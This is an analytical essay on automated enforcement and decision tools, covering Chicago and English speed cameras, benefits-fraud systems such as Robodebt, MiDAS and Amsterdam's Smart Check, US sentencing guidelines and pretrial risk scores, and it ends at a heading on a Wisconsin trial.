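Even if every camera treats drivers equally, residents of some neighbourhoods can get more tickets than residents of others. Sutton and Tilahun studied 2.7 million tickets that Chicago households received between 2016 and 2019. The average household got 0.38 speeding tickets a year, but the rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.94 across census tracts (small areas that the census uses). The tracts with the highest rates were mostly majority-Black, followed by majority-Latino ones.

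The number of cameras within three miles of people's homes did not follow the same racial pattern as the tickets, so the pattern cannot be explained by the city putting more cameras near Black and Latino residents. The researchers did not know how far or where people drove, and someone who drives across the city every day passes more cameras than someone who works at home. The ticket rates alone therefore cannot show that residents of one tract drive worse than residents of another.

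The type of site matters as well as the number of cameras. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway issued about 170% more tickets than otherwise similar cameras. They made up 12.8% of the red-light cameras but issued 32% of the tickets. In majority-Black areas, 21.2% of red-light cameras were this close to a freeway, compared with 10.4% in majority-white and other areas and 7.6% in majority-Latino areas. All else equal, that difference would lead the average camera in a majority-Black area to issue about 16% more tickets than one in a majority-white area for the same traffic. Some of those tickets go to people who live elsewhere, so this can explain only some of the gap between households.

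Two people who run red lights equally often will pay different amounts in fines over a year if only one of them has to pass a camera on the way to work. Defenders of the cameras can reply that everyone who got a ticket had broken the law. That is a good reason not to cancel a driver's fine, but it doesn't settle whether the burden is fair.

Police patrols can create the same inequality. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops across police beats in ten American cities, adjusting for how much people drove there and how often they sped. On average, beats with a larger share of non-white residents had more stops than the driving would explain. The cities differed greatly, though, with a strong pattern in Mesa, Arizona, and the reverse in Houston. Unequal exposure is easier to investigate with cameras, because a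 fixed camera stays in one place and records every ticket it produces.

Identical fines also become unequal when people can't pay on time. *Lightfoot admits speed cameras hurt low-income Chicagoans more*, by the advocacy group Illinois Policy, summarises the study's finding that nearly half of the tickets issued to low-income residents incurred late fees and other penalties, compared with 17% of those issued to upper-income drivers. These could raise a $100 ticket to $244. Streetsblog Chicago's *UIC study* (2022) reported that the city responded by planning a 50% discount for low-income residents. Officials don't need to judge who deserves such a discount, as long as the city defines "low-income" in advance.

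### Fewer injuries, more money

Cameras also seem to prevent injuries, and they would be hard to defend if they only spread fines more evenly. The Chicago study estimated that speed cameras cut severe and fatal injuries by 15% between 2015 and 2017, compared with the number expected without them. Streetsblog Chicago's *What should we do about the racial disparities* (2022) reports that the same study credited the cameras with preventing 204 injuries and deaths of all kinds. Road Safety GB's *Government should review national speed limits 'as soon as possible'* (2018) cites a higher British figure, a 36% fall in fatal and serious collisions, for cameras that measure average speed over a stretch of road.

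The British cameras may work better because drivers can't brake briefly and then speed up again. But estimates of this kind can be too high if governments put cameras where crashes have recently been unusually frequent, since crashes there would probably have fallen anyway. For ordinary fixed cameras in a large city, 15% is a reasonable working figure, though it comes from one programme over three years.

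Cameras also bring in money, so drivers often suspect that authorities place them to raise revenue. In January 2026 Lord Clarke of Nottingham, a Conservative member of Britain's House of Lords, complained that the M1 motorway through Bedfordshire always seemed to have a temporary 60-mile-an-hour limit, whatever the traffic. He asked whether some highway authorities were tempted to use such limits to raise revenue (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister said the limits were for safety and traffic management, and promised to ask about the M1.

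Neither man offered evidence about that road. Better evidence that money influences enforcement comes from Saskatchewan, where police seem to have made less effort in towns whose fines earned the province less. That study was about officers, but the people who choose camera sites may face the same temptation. A speed camera that works perfectly earns nothing, because everyone slows down, so an authority that relies on the income has a reason to prefer sites where drivers keep getting caught, such as Chicago's busy junctions near freeways. Such a site might be dangerous, or it might have a badly designed junction that a different layout would fix, and the number of tickets doesn't show which. Criteria based on collisions and speeds, like Police Scotland's, offer some protection against choosing sites for their income.

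Private contractors can also have an interest in the number of tickets. Where a contractor makes the first decision about the images, as in Chicago, paying it for each ticket would reward it for approving doubtful ones. A flat fee would avoid this, as would leaving the whole review to people whose employer gains nothing from the result.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

Some English motorways have variable speed limits, which operators lower to smooth traffic and later raise again. Overhead signs show the current limit and cameras enforce it, so the signs and cameras have to change together. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, began upgrading the cameras in 2019.

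After the upgrade, the cameras and signs were sometimes out of sync. National Highways describes the delay as slight in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), and Toth puts it at around ten seconds in *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers wrongly fined* (2025).

If a sign changes from 50 to 60 and a driver speeds up to 58, a camera still applying the old limit records an offence. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that other drivers had too little time to slow down after a change (Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*).

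The fault was discovered after a driver on the M5 motorway challenged a speeding accusation. In September 2025 National Highways told the government about a problem on the M5, and in October it reported that the problem was national. On 17 October it had its supplier stop sending the police data from variable speed limits, and the public learned of the fault in December.

National Highways counted about 2,650 false activations among more than six million activations since 2021. That is roughly one in 2,300, or about four a year for each of the 154 cameras involved. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, explains that not every false activation led to a penalty, because the police examine the evidence and decide what to do. But the police's review did not expose the fault, presumably because the evidence looked normal.

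Police chiefs told forces to cancel all pending cases from the cameras, including those the fault hadn't affected. Tens of thousands of people no longer had to attend speed awareness courses, and forces dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of those drivers had probably been speeding. The government promised to refund fines, remove penalty points and correct prosecutions for drivers whom the police had wrongly penalised. It also invited claims for other losses, such as the cost of losing a licence. Some losses are hard to prove, and one peer pointed out that insurers often won't say how much of a higher premium is due to penalty points.

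Lightwood ordered National Highways to search its records back to 2019, and the government commissioned a review. Tracey Westall led it, according to the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026). Westall was a non-executive director of the same department, so the title overstates the review's independence.

Ministers had announced an approved solution in December 2025, but *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reported that it was still in testing ten months later. Westall's report came out in November 2026. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a hostile but well-documented blog post, quotes the report's main findings. National Highways first heard of a problem in January 2025, and National Highways and others then missed ten opportunities to deal with it. Staff made wrong assumptions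 about the cause and scale, and managers were slow to take charge.

By then, testing had also revealed a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office withdrew the cameras' type approval, the official certification they need for enforcement. According to Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*, this in effect made them unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement.

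### One fault or many separate mistakes

An officer's mistakes usually affect one driver at a time and have no common cause. Nobody could list the Florida drivers who would have got a discount if they had been white. The English fault had a single cause and left records, so National Highways could search for the false activations and the police could contact the drivers. The fault also had no obvious connection with race, since it affected whoever passed just after the limit changed.

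But a shared fault repeats until somebody finds it. A driver with a single doubtful ticket has little reason to suspect a national problem, and an official who receives the complaint has little reason to believe it. Once the fault is public, it casts doubt on valid fines too. A police force that finds one dishonest officer can review that officer's tickets, whereas the English police dropped every pending case from the affected cameras.

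Other governments have had similar trouble. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. In November 2026, police in South Australia withdrew 8,000 fines worth $4.7 million because mobile cameras had not met requirements, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026).

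The minister told the Lords that the English fault came from the interaction of two systems, so testing each device separately would not necessarily have caught it. He also said that enforcement cameras go through an audit, though he couldn't describe it in detail. A useful audit would have compared the time on each camera record with the sign's log of when the limit changed. Even a small random sample, repeated every month, would have had some chance of finding an error that occurred once in 2,300 activations, and a sample of records from just after limit changes would have had a much better chance.

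Human review works best when the mistake is visible in the picture. Some newer cameras use image-recognition software to look for drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seat belts. A reviewer can see from the photograph that the "phone" is a wallet. On the English motorways, the measured speed was presumably correct, but the camera applied the wrong limit, which no photograph of the car would reveal.

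## Why did automated benefits-fraud systems fail?

Benefits agencies can't measure fraud directly, the way a speed camera measures speed, so they infer it from tax records, employers' reports and claimants' own statements. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands partly automated their search for overpayments and fraud, and all three demanded money from large numbers of people who owed little or nothing. Amsterdam and the British government have since tried a more cautious approach, in which the system only selects people for an official to check.

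### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid social security. The amount a claimant should get depends on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The Department of Human Services divided the tax office's figure evenly across the period and compared the result with the income the claimant had reported, a method that became known as income averaging.

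Suppose a cleaner earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned $1,000 in each one and hid $13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented but typical kind of rule), she appears to have been overpaid by $450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a calculated debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

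Averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular or has stopped, so the method was least reliable for the group it was mainly used to assess.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment approving compensation for the victims, describes what happened next. If the claimant didn't provide enough information to explain the discrepancy, the department decided that they owed the money. It could then deduct the debt from later benefits, seize a tax refund or take the money from a bank account. The department had no evidence of what the cleaner earned in any particular fortnight, but she had to find some, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The department treated claimants who had moved house and never saw the letter the same as those who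 couldn't answer it.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The warnings about Robodebt

The Robodebt program did not match the law, and the mismatch was not a programming error. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, and that averaging income might not be consistent with it. A February 2015 briefing to ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would not change. A Royal Commission, whose report Beach quotes, found that the statement about assessing income was false. It also found that Scott Morrison,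 then the social services minister, had failed to ask why the legal position had reversed and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled.

Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. The commission described a sense of pressure spreading down through the departments.

Tribunals that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it on everyone else. Beach thinks the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, yet the scheme continued for more than two years after that. While the scheme was running, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. The commission called this an abuse of power.

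The court approved a first settlement of about $112 million in 2021. The commission then revealed thousands of documents, which victims used to argue that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid money they didn't owe can choose a fixed $1,750 or an individual assessment, but only if they registered in time, which most did not. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

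SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That roughly equals the false debts plus the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money that nobody owed. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

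### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which automated accusations of fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and other records. When these conflicted, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because their benefits had ended. If a claimant didn't reply, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with interest, add a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seize wages and tax refunds.

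Fraud requires intent, and conflicting records don't prove it. An employer may have assigned wages to the wrong week, or a claimant may have misread a form. Claimants who sued over the system also alleged that it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over fortnights.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. In a first batch of 22,427 cases, it found that 93% involved no fraud. The full review covered about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone, and about 85% were wrong. Of some 22,600 findings in which staff had played a part, 44% were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much their involvement helped. But the 44% error rate shows that involving staff was not enough to make the findings reliable.

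In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state then agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, often described as an algorithm scandal, came from a severe reading of the law. Parents received an allowance towards the cost of childcare and paid the rest themselves. For years, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

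Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €8,000, and the parent can prove she paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she owes €8,000. Under a proportional reading, she has accounted for 95% of the cost, so she keeps 95% of the allowance and owes €400. Officials and judges applied the harsher reading to tens of thousands of families. The country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportional reading.

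The tax authority also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should examine. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found its use discriminatory. The model made some families more likely to face a check, and under the tax authority's reading of the law, a small gap in their paperwork left them with a ruinous debt. A fairer model would have spread the debts across a different mix of families without making them smaller. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

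### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam had these failures in mind when it developed Smart Check. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reports that the city wanted to make its welfare system more efficient without secrecy or biased algorithms. City staff already checked welfare applications for mistakes and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, explains that Smart Check copied this first screening.

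The model calculated a risk score from municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and previous claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of Dutch government algorithms), says that it used 15 data points and learned from past cases. An employee checked each result.

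The city took more care than most. It brought in academics and consultants, chose a type of model that people could explain, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the developers corrected for it. But Lighthouse Reports found that in a live pilot the system was still biased and no better than the caseworkers. The remaining biases included one against women, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city then abandoned the system, and the register lists its end date as September 2023.

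A correction that works on old applications can fail on new ones because the applicants have changed, or because reducing errors for one group increases them for another. Past cases can also be unreliable training data. If caseworkers used to investigate one group more thoroughly, they will have found more mistakes in that group, and a model trained on their files will treat its members as riskier.

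The pilot succeeded in revealing the problem before the city relied on the system. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam also disclosed the model and the pilot data. The finding on effectiveness matters as much as the finding on bias, because even if Smart Check had been perfectly fair, the city would have had little reason to replace the first screening with it.

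### Britain's test on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026). Universal Credit is a national benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and the department reviews claims that it thinks may be incorrect. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of these reviews, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years.

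There is a reasonable case for a better way of choosing which benefit claims to review. The Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review* says the Department for Work and Pensions expected about 30% of reviews to find something wrong. A model that chose more accurately would spare some of the claimants in the other 70% an unnecessary review.

Outsiders have little information for judging the test. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This answer is compatible with the test because a review of a claim's accuracy is not officially a fraud investigation.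 The two may seem the same to a claimant, however, since a review can require months of bank statements.

The department has published figures on bias for an older model, which looks for fraud in requests for advances. Advances are early payments for people who can't wait for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. An official examines each request the model rates as high-risk and decides whether to pay. The assessment compares how often the model refers people from different groups and how often officials then refuse to pay them. The department counts each refusal as a correct referral.

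Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, and referrals were correct about equally often in both groups. The published figures are ratios, so to show what they mean for honest claimants, the table below assumes that the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests in each comparison group and that half of those referrals are correct.

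| Group (and comparison group) | Referred per 10,000 | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 280 | 81 | 199 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 227 | 110 | 117 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 83 | 10 | 73 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 37 | 10 | 27 |

On these assumptions, an older claimant's request is about four times as likely to be wrongly referred as a younger claimant's. Non-UK nationals face more than twice as many wrongful referrals as UK nationals, even though referrals are about equally accurate for both groups.

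Checking whether two ratios fall on the same side of 1 is a poor test of fairness. The department calls its result for couples "good" because couples are less likely than single claimants both to be referred and to have a correct referral, which puts both ratios below 1. But couples' referrals are correct only about a quarter as often as single claimants', so couples can still face more wrongful referrals.

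The department concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It could not check for disparities by race, sex or disability because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about them. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry after receiving assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That would rule out the most direct kind of discrimination, but other information about a claim may still be correlated with nationality.

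A wrongful referral does far less harm here than a Robodebt letter. The median delay for an advance that an official approved was one day, although a day matters to someone with no money for food. The savings are also modest. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. He credited the department's controls as a whole with preventing much larger losses, but acknowledged that the department has no programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

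### Which fault did the damage?

The three systems that did the most harm had several faults at once.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Averages as proof of debt, which was unlawful | Conflicting records or silence as proof of fraud | Full repayment for a partial failure of proof |
| Data | Totals that hid fortnightly earnings | Inconsistent reports from employers and claimants | Risk model that used nationality |
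| Burden of proof | On the claimant | On the claimant | On the parent |
| Human review | Little before a debt was raised | None in about 40,000 cases | Staff and judges, applying the same harsh rule |
| Scale | About 433,000 people | Over 60,000 findings reviewed | Tens of thousands of families |

Robodebt's most basic fault was that its rule was unlawful. If the department had obeyed the law, it would have needed evidence of actual fortnightly income, and the cleaner's debt could not have arisen. The tax office's data was accurate enough for taxing people and became inadequate only when officials used it to work out their income in single fortnights.

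The burden of proof mattered almost as much. If the department had used averaging only to decide whose earnings to check, and had dropped the matter unless it found evidence of undeclared earnings, it would have sent many pointless letters but raised few false debts. It would also have found some real overpayments, because some people who answered a Robodebt letter supplied figures showing that they owed money. The new settlement pays these people nothing, which Beach considered fair.

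Human review is an unreliable safeguard. It failed in 44% of the Michigan findings that involved staff, and in the Netherlands both officials and judges enforced the ruinous debts. Reviewers can't correct a rule they have to accept. The Australian tribunals did better because their members were free to reject the department's method, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed.

Robodebt reached more than 8,000 people a month on average. Although that scale did not make any single debt wrong, automation made doubtful cases more worthwhile to pursue. An official who has to telephone an employer before alleging a debt has a reason to drop such cases, but when a program sends the letter, each one costs the department almost nothing and may bring in a few thousand dollars.

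Other systems fail for more technical reasons. For example, the code behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers, departed from the legislation. Robodebt's program did what the people in charge wanted, so better programming would not have prevented its failure.

### Were any of these systems meant to restrain officials?

Australia's government built Robodebt to save money. Michigan's agency used MiDAS to find and penalise fraud, and the Dutch tax authority was also trying to catch fraud. None of the three systems was mainly meant to stop officials from favouring friends or mistreating a disliked group. They made it easier for the state to accuse people, whereas a system designed to restrain officials would make some accusations impossible. A program could block any debt unless the file contained a payslip or bank record for every fortnight in question. That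 rule would have prevented nearly every false Robodebt, provided that ministers who wanted the savings could not have it removed.

These failures are weak evidence against using fixed criteria to limit discretion, but stronger evidence against assuming that consistency is enough. Robodebt applied the same calculation to everyone, whether or not a clerk disliked them. A system designed to restrain officials would do the same, so an error in its rule would affect everyone the rule covered. It would also prevent a sensible clerk from reading the file and dropping the case. The Dutch affair suggests not relying too heavily on such clerks, since officials handled thousands of files without the practice changing.

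Smart Check comes closest to a test of the remedy. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, hoped it would remove bias and improve efficiency, according to a story published by the Pulitzer Center, but it did neither. This is a reason to doubt that a score trained on officials' past decisions will be fairer than the officials. It is much weaker evidence against a coded rule with published conditions, because such a rule doesn't learn from old files and people can debate its conditions before anyone applies them.

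The British advances model includes a more modest restraint that other agencies could copy. Officials receive some low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, and the department doesn't tell them the risk rating or that a model made the referral, so they can't refuse a payment just because the model rated the request high-risk. The department can also see how often they refuse requests the model rated low-risk.

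## Do sentencing and bail tools change what judges do?

From 1987 to 2005, American federal judges had to follow a sentencing table. This made a sentence depend less on which judge a defendant got, but prosecutors were still free to choose the charges. Many American courts now give judges a risk score that they can ignore. The scores have changed some decisions, but researchers have found little sign that they reduce crime.

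### The federal sentencing grid

Before the sentencing guidelines, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the maximum in the statute. Congress wanted to reduce the differences between judges' sentences, so it created a commission to write the guidelines. The guidelines worked much like a coded rule, though they didn't need a computer.

The judge placed the offence on a scale of 43 levels and the defendant in one of six categories of criminal record. A table gave a sentencing range in months for each combination. If a man robs a bank, shows a gun and promptly pleads guilty, the robbery starts at level 20, the bank adds 2, the gun adds 5 and the plea takes off 3. The range at the resulting level, 24, is 51 to 63 months for a first offender and 100 to 125 months for someone in the worst category.

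Judges could choose any sentence within the range. To go outside it, they had to find a circumstance that the commission had not adequately considered. The Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* says courts treated this as an extremely high burden. Judges also decided many of the facts that set the level, such as the quantity of drugs. They only had to find a fact more likely than not, while a jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

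In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising the mandatory range based on facts that no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines but made them advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they can sentence outside it. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more freedom by requiring appeals courts to defer to them and by letting them depart from the range because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

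### After *Booker*

Federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Judges in the same courthouse should therefore get a similar mix of defendants, and a lasting difference in their average sentences probably comes from the judges themselves. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used this approach to study almost 400,000 defendants and found that disparities between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. The effects of circumstances the guidelines ignored should mostly average out over many randomly assigned cases, so fitting sentences to those circumstances, as a defender of discretion might say judges were doing, is unlikely to explain the disparities by itself.

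The effect on racial disparities is less clear. *Free at Last?*, a later article by Yang, reviews conflicting studies. Starr and Rehavi found no change immediately after *Booker*. Fischman and Schanzenbach found that disparities grew after the later decisions, but they attributed most of the increase to mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress sets and judges must follow regardless of the guidelines.

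Prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge that carries a mandatory minimum. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr followed cases from arrest to sentencing and found that Black defendants got sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges, particularly those with mandatory minimums, explained most of this gap. A study that compared only people convicted of the same offence would have missed the effect of these charges.

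In the bank robbery, the prosecutor's choice of charge can roughly double the sentence for the same conduct. Showing a gun during a violent crime is a separate federal offence that adds at least seven years to the sentence for the crime itself. If the prosecutor charges it, the gun no longer adds 5 levels to the robbery, so the first offender's range for the robbery falls to 30 to 37 months. The extra 84 months bring the total to at least 114. A judge can do little about this, even now that the grid is advisory. Prosecutors may also influence the facts that determine a sentence. Researchers suspect this because drug cases cluster just above the weights that trigger longer terms.

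### Kentucky's judges and the recommendation to release

Supporters of risk scores hoped that better predictions would let courts jail fewer people without more crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites a simulation in which letting an algorithm decide whom to detain before trial cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. But in practice judges make these decisions, and the algorithm's score is only advice.

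Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail then rose by 13 percentage points. But The Intercept (2020) reports that judges later returned to their earlier practices, and that more than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

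The initial rise may have come more from the advice that accompanied the predictions than from the predictions themselves. Kentucky's judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011. The new policy required them to consider it and recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, and found that lenient decisions for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups rose by about 50%.

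Some of that rise could have come from judges who had never looked at the risk level until the policy made them. Albright estimated that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases and, after allowing for the rest, concluded that the recommendation alone had increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation also raised the chance of lenient bail by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing from the score that wasn't already obvious.

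Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge, but a judge who followed official advice can share the blame with whoever designed the tool. Removing a recommendation may have the opposite effect, since release rates in US immigration detention halved after officials stopped a similar tool from recommending release.

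Research by Albright in 2019 found that Kentucky judges were more likely to ignore the state's recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. Criminal Legal News' *Risk assessment tools perpetuate inherent biases and prejudices*, which credits that research to Stevenson, quotes her as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. A court could therefore apply the same formula to everyone and still treat defendants unequally, because judges choose when to follow it.

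### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence without prison or jail. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range.

Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff. These people pose nearly the same risk, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. However, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders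 the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for Virginia's risk score for nonviolent offenders with those who weren't, before and after the state introduced it. Total incarceration did not change, but judges incarcerated people with low scores less and people with high scores more. That shift should have reduced crime if the score gave judges new information about risk. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

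Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Virginia's tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

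If the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, these judges ignored useful information. But if a sentence should also reflect how much the offender is to blame, the score measured only part of what they had to decide, so they weren't necessarily predicting badly. A state that replaced the judges with the tool would be treating crime prevention as the only purpose of a sentence, perhaps without debating that choice.

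The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities widened in the courts where it influenced judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores.

Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, although Virginia had designed the tool for these cases to allow longer sentences but not shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, which resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky. Politics can also make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct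 among defendants changed little.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk scores are unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from them. Federal judges faced such a penalty before *Booker*, because an appeals court could overturn a sentence outside the sentencing guidelines' range.

### When judges overrule the score

An override is useful if the judge knows something that the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested how often this is true in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They examined 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020, which 62 judges decided with the help of a risk score. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

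A judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer of them miss a court date or get arrested again, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or are rearrested. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 11 of those would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge did worse than the algorithm.

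The judge kept in jail some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so nobody knows what they would have done if freed. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used the records of those defendants to estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved.

In a study by Angelova and colleagues, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked at random. The 90% figure also appears in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

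The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

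A court that wanted to let only the better judges override the score could not reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. Training may be more practical, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail.

The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The results are strong evidence against quick overrides based on a file, but weaker evidence against overrides by a judge who has time to question the defendant and hear from a lawyer.

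### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

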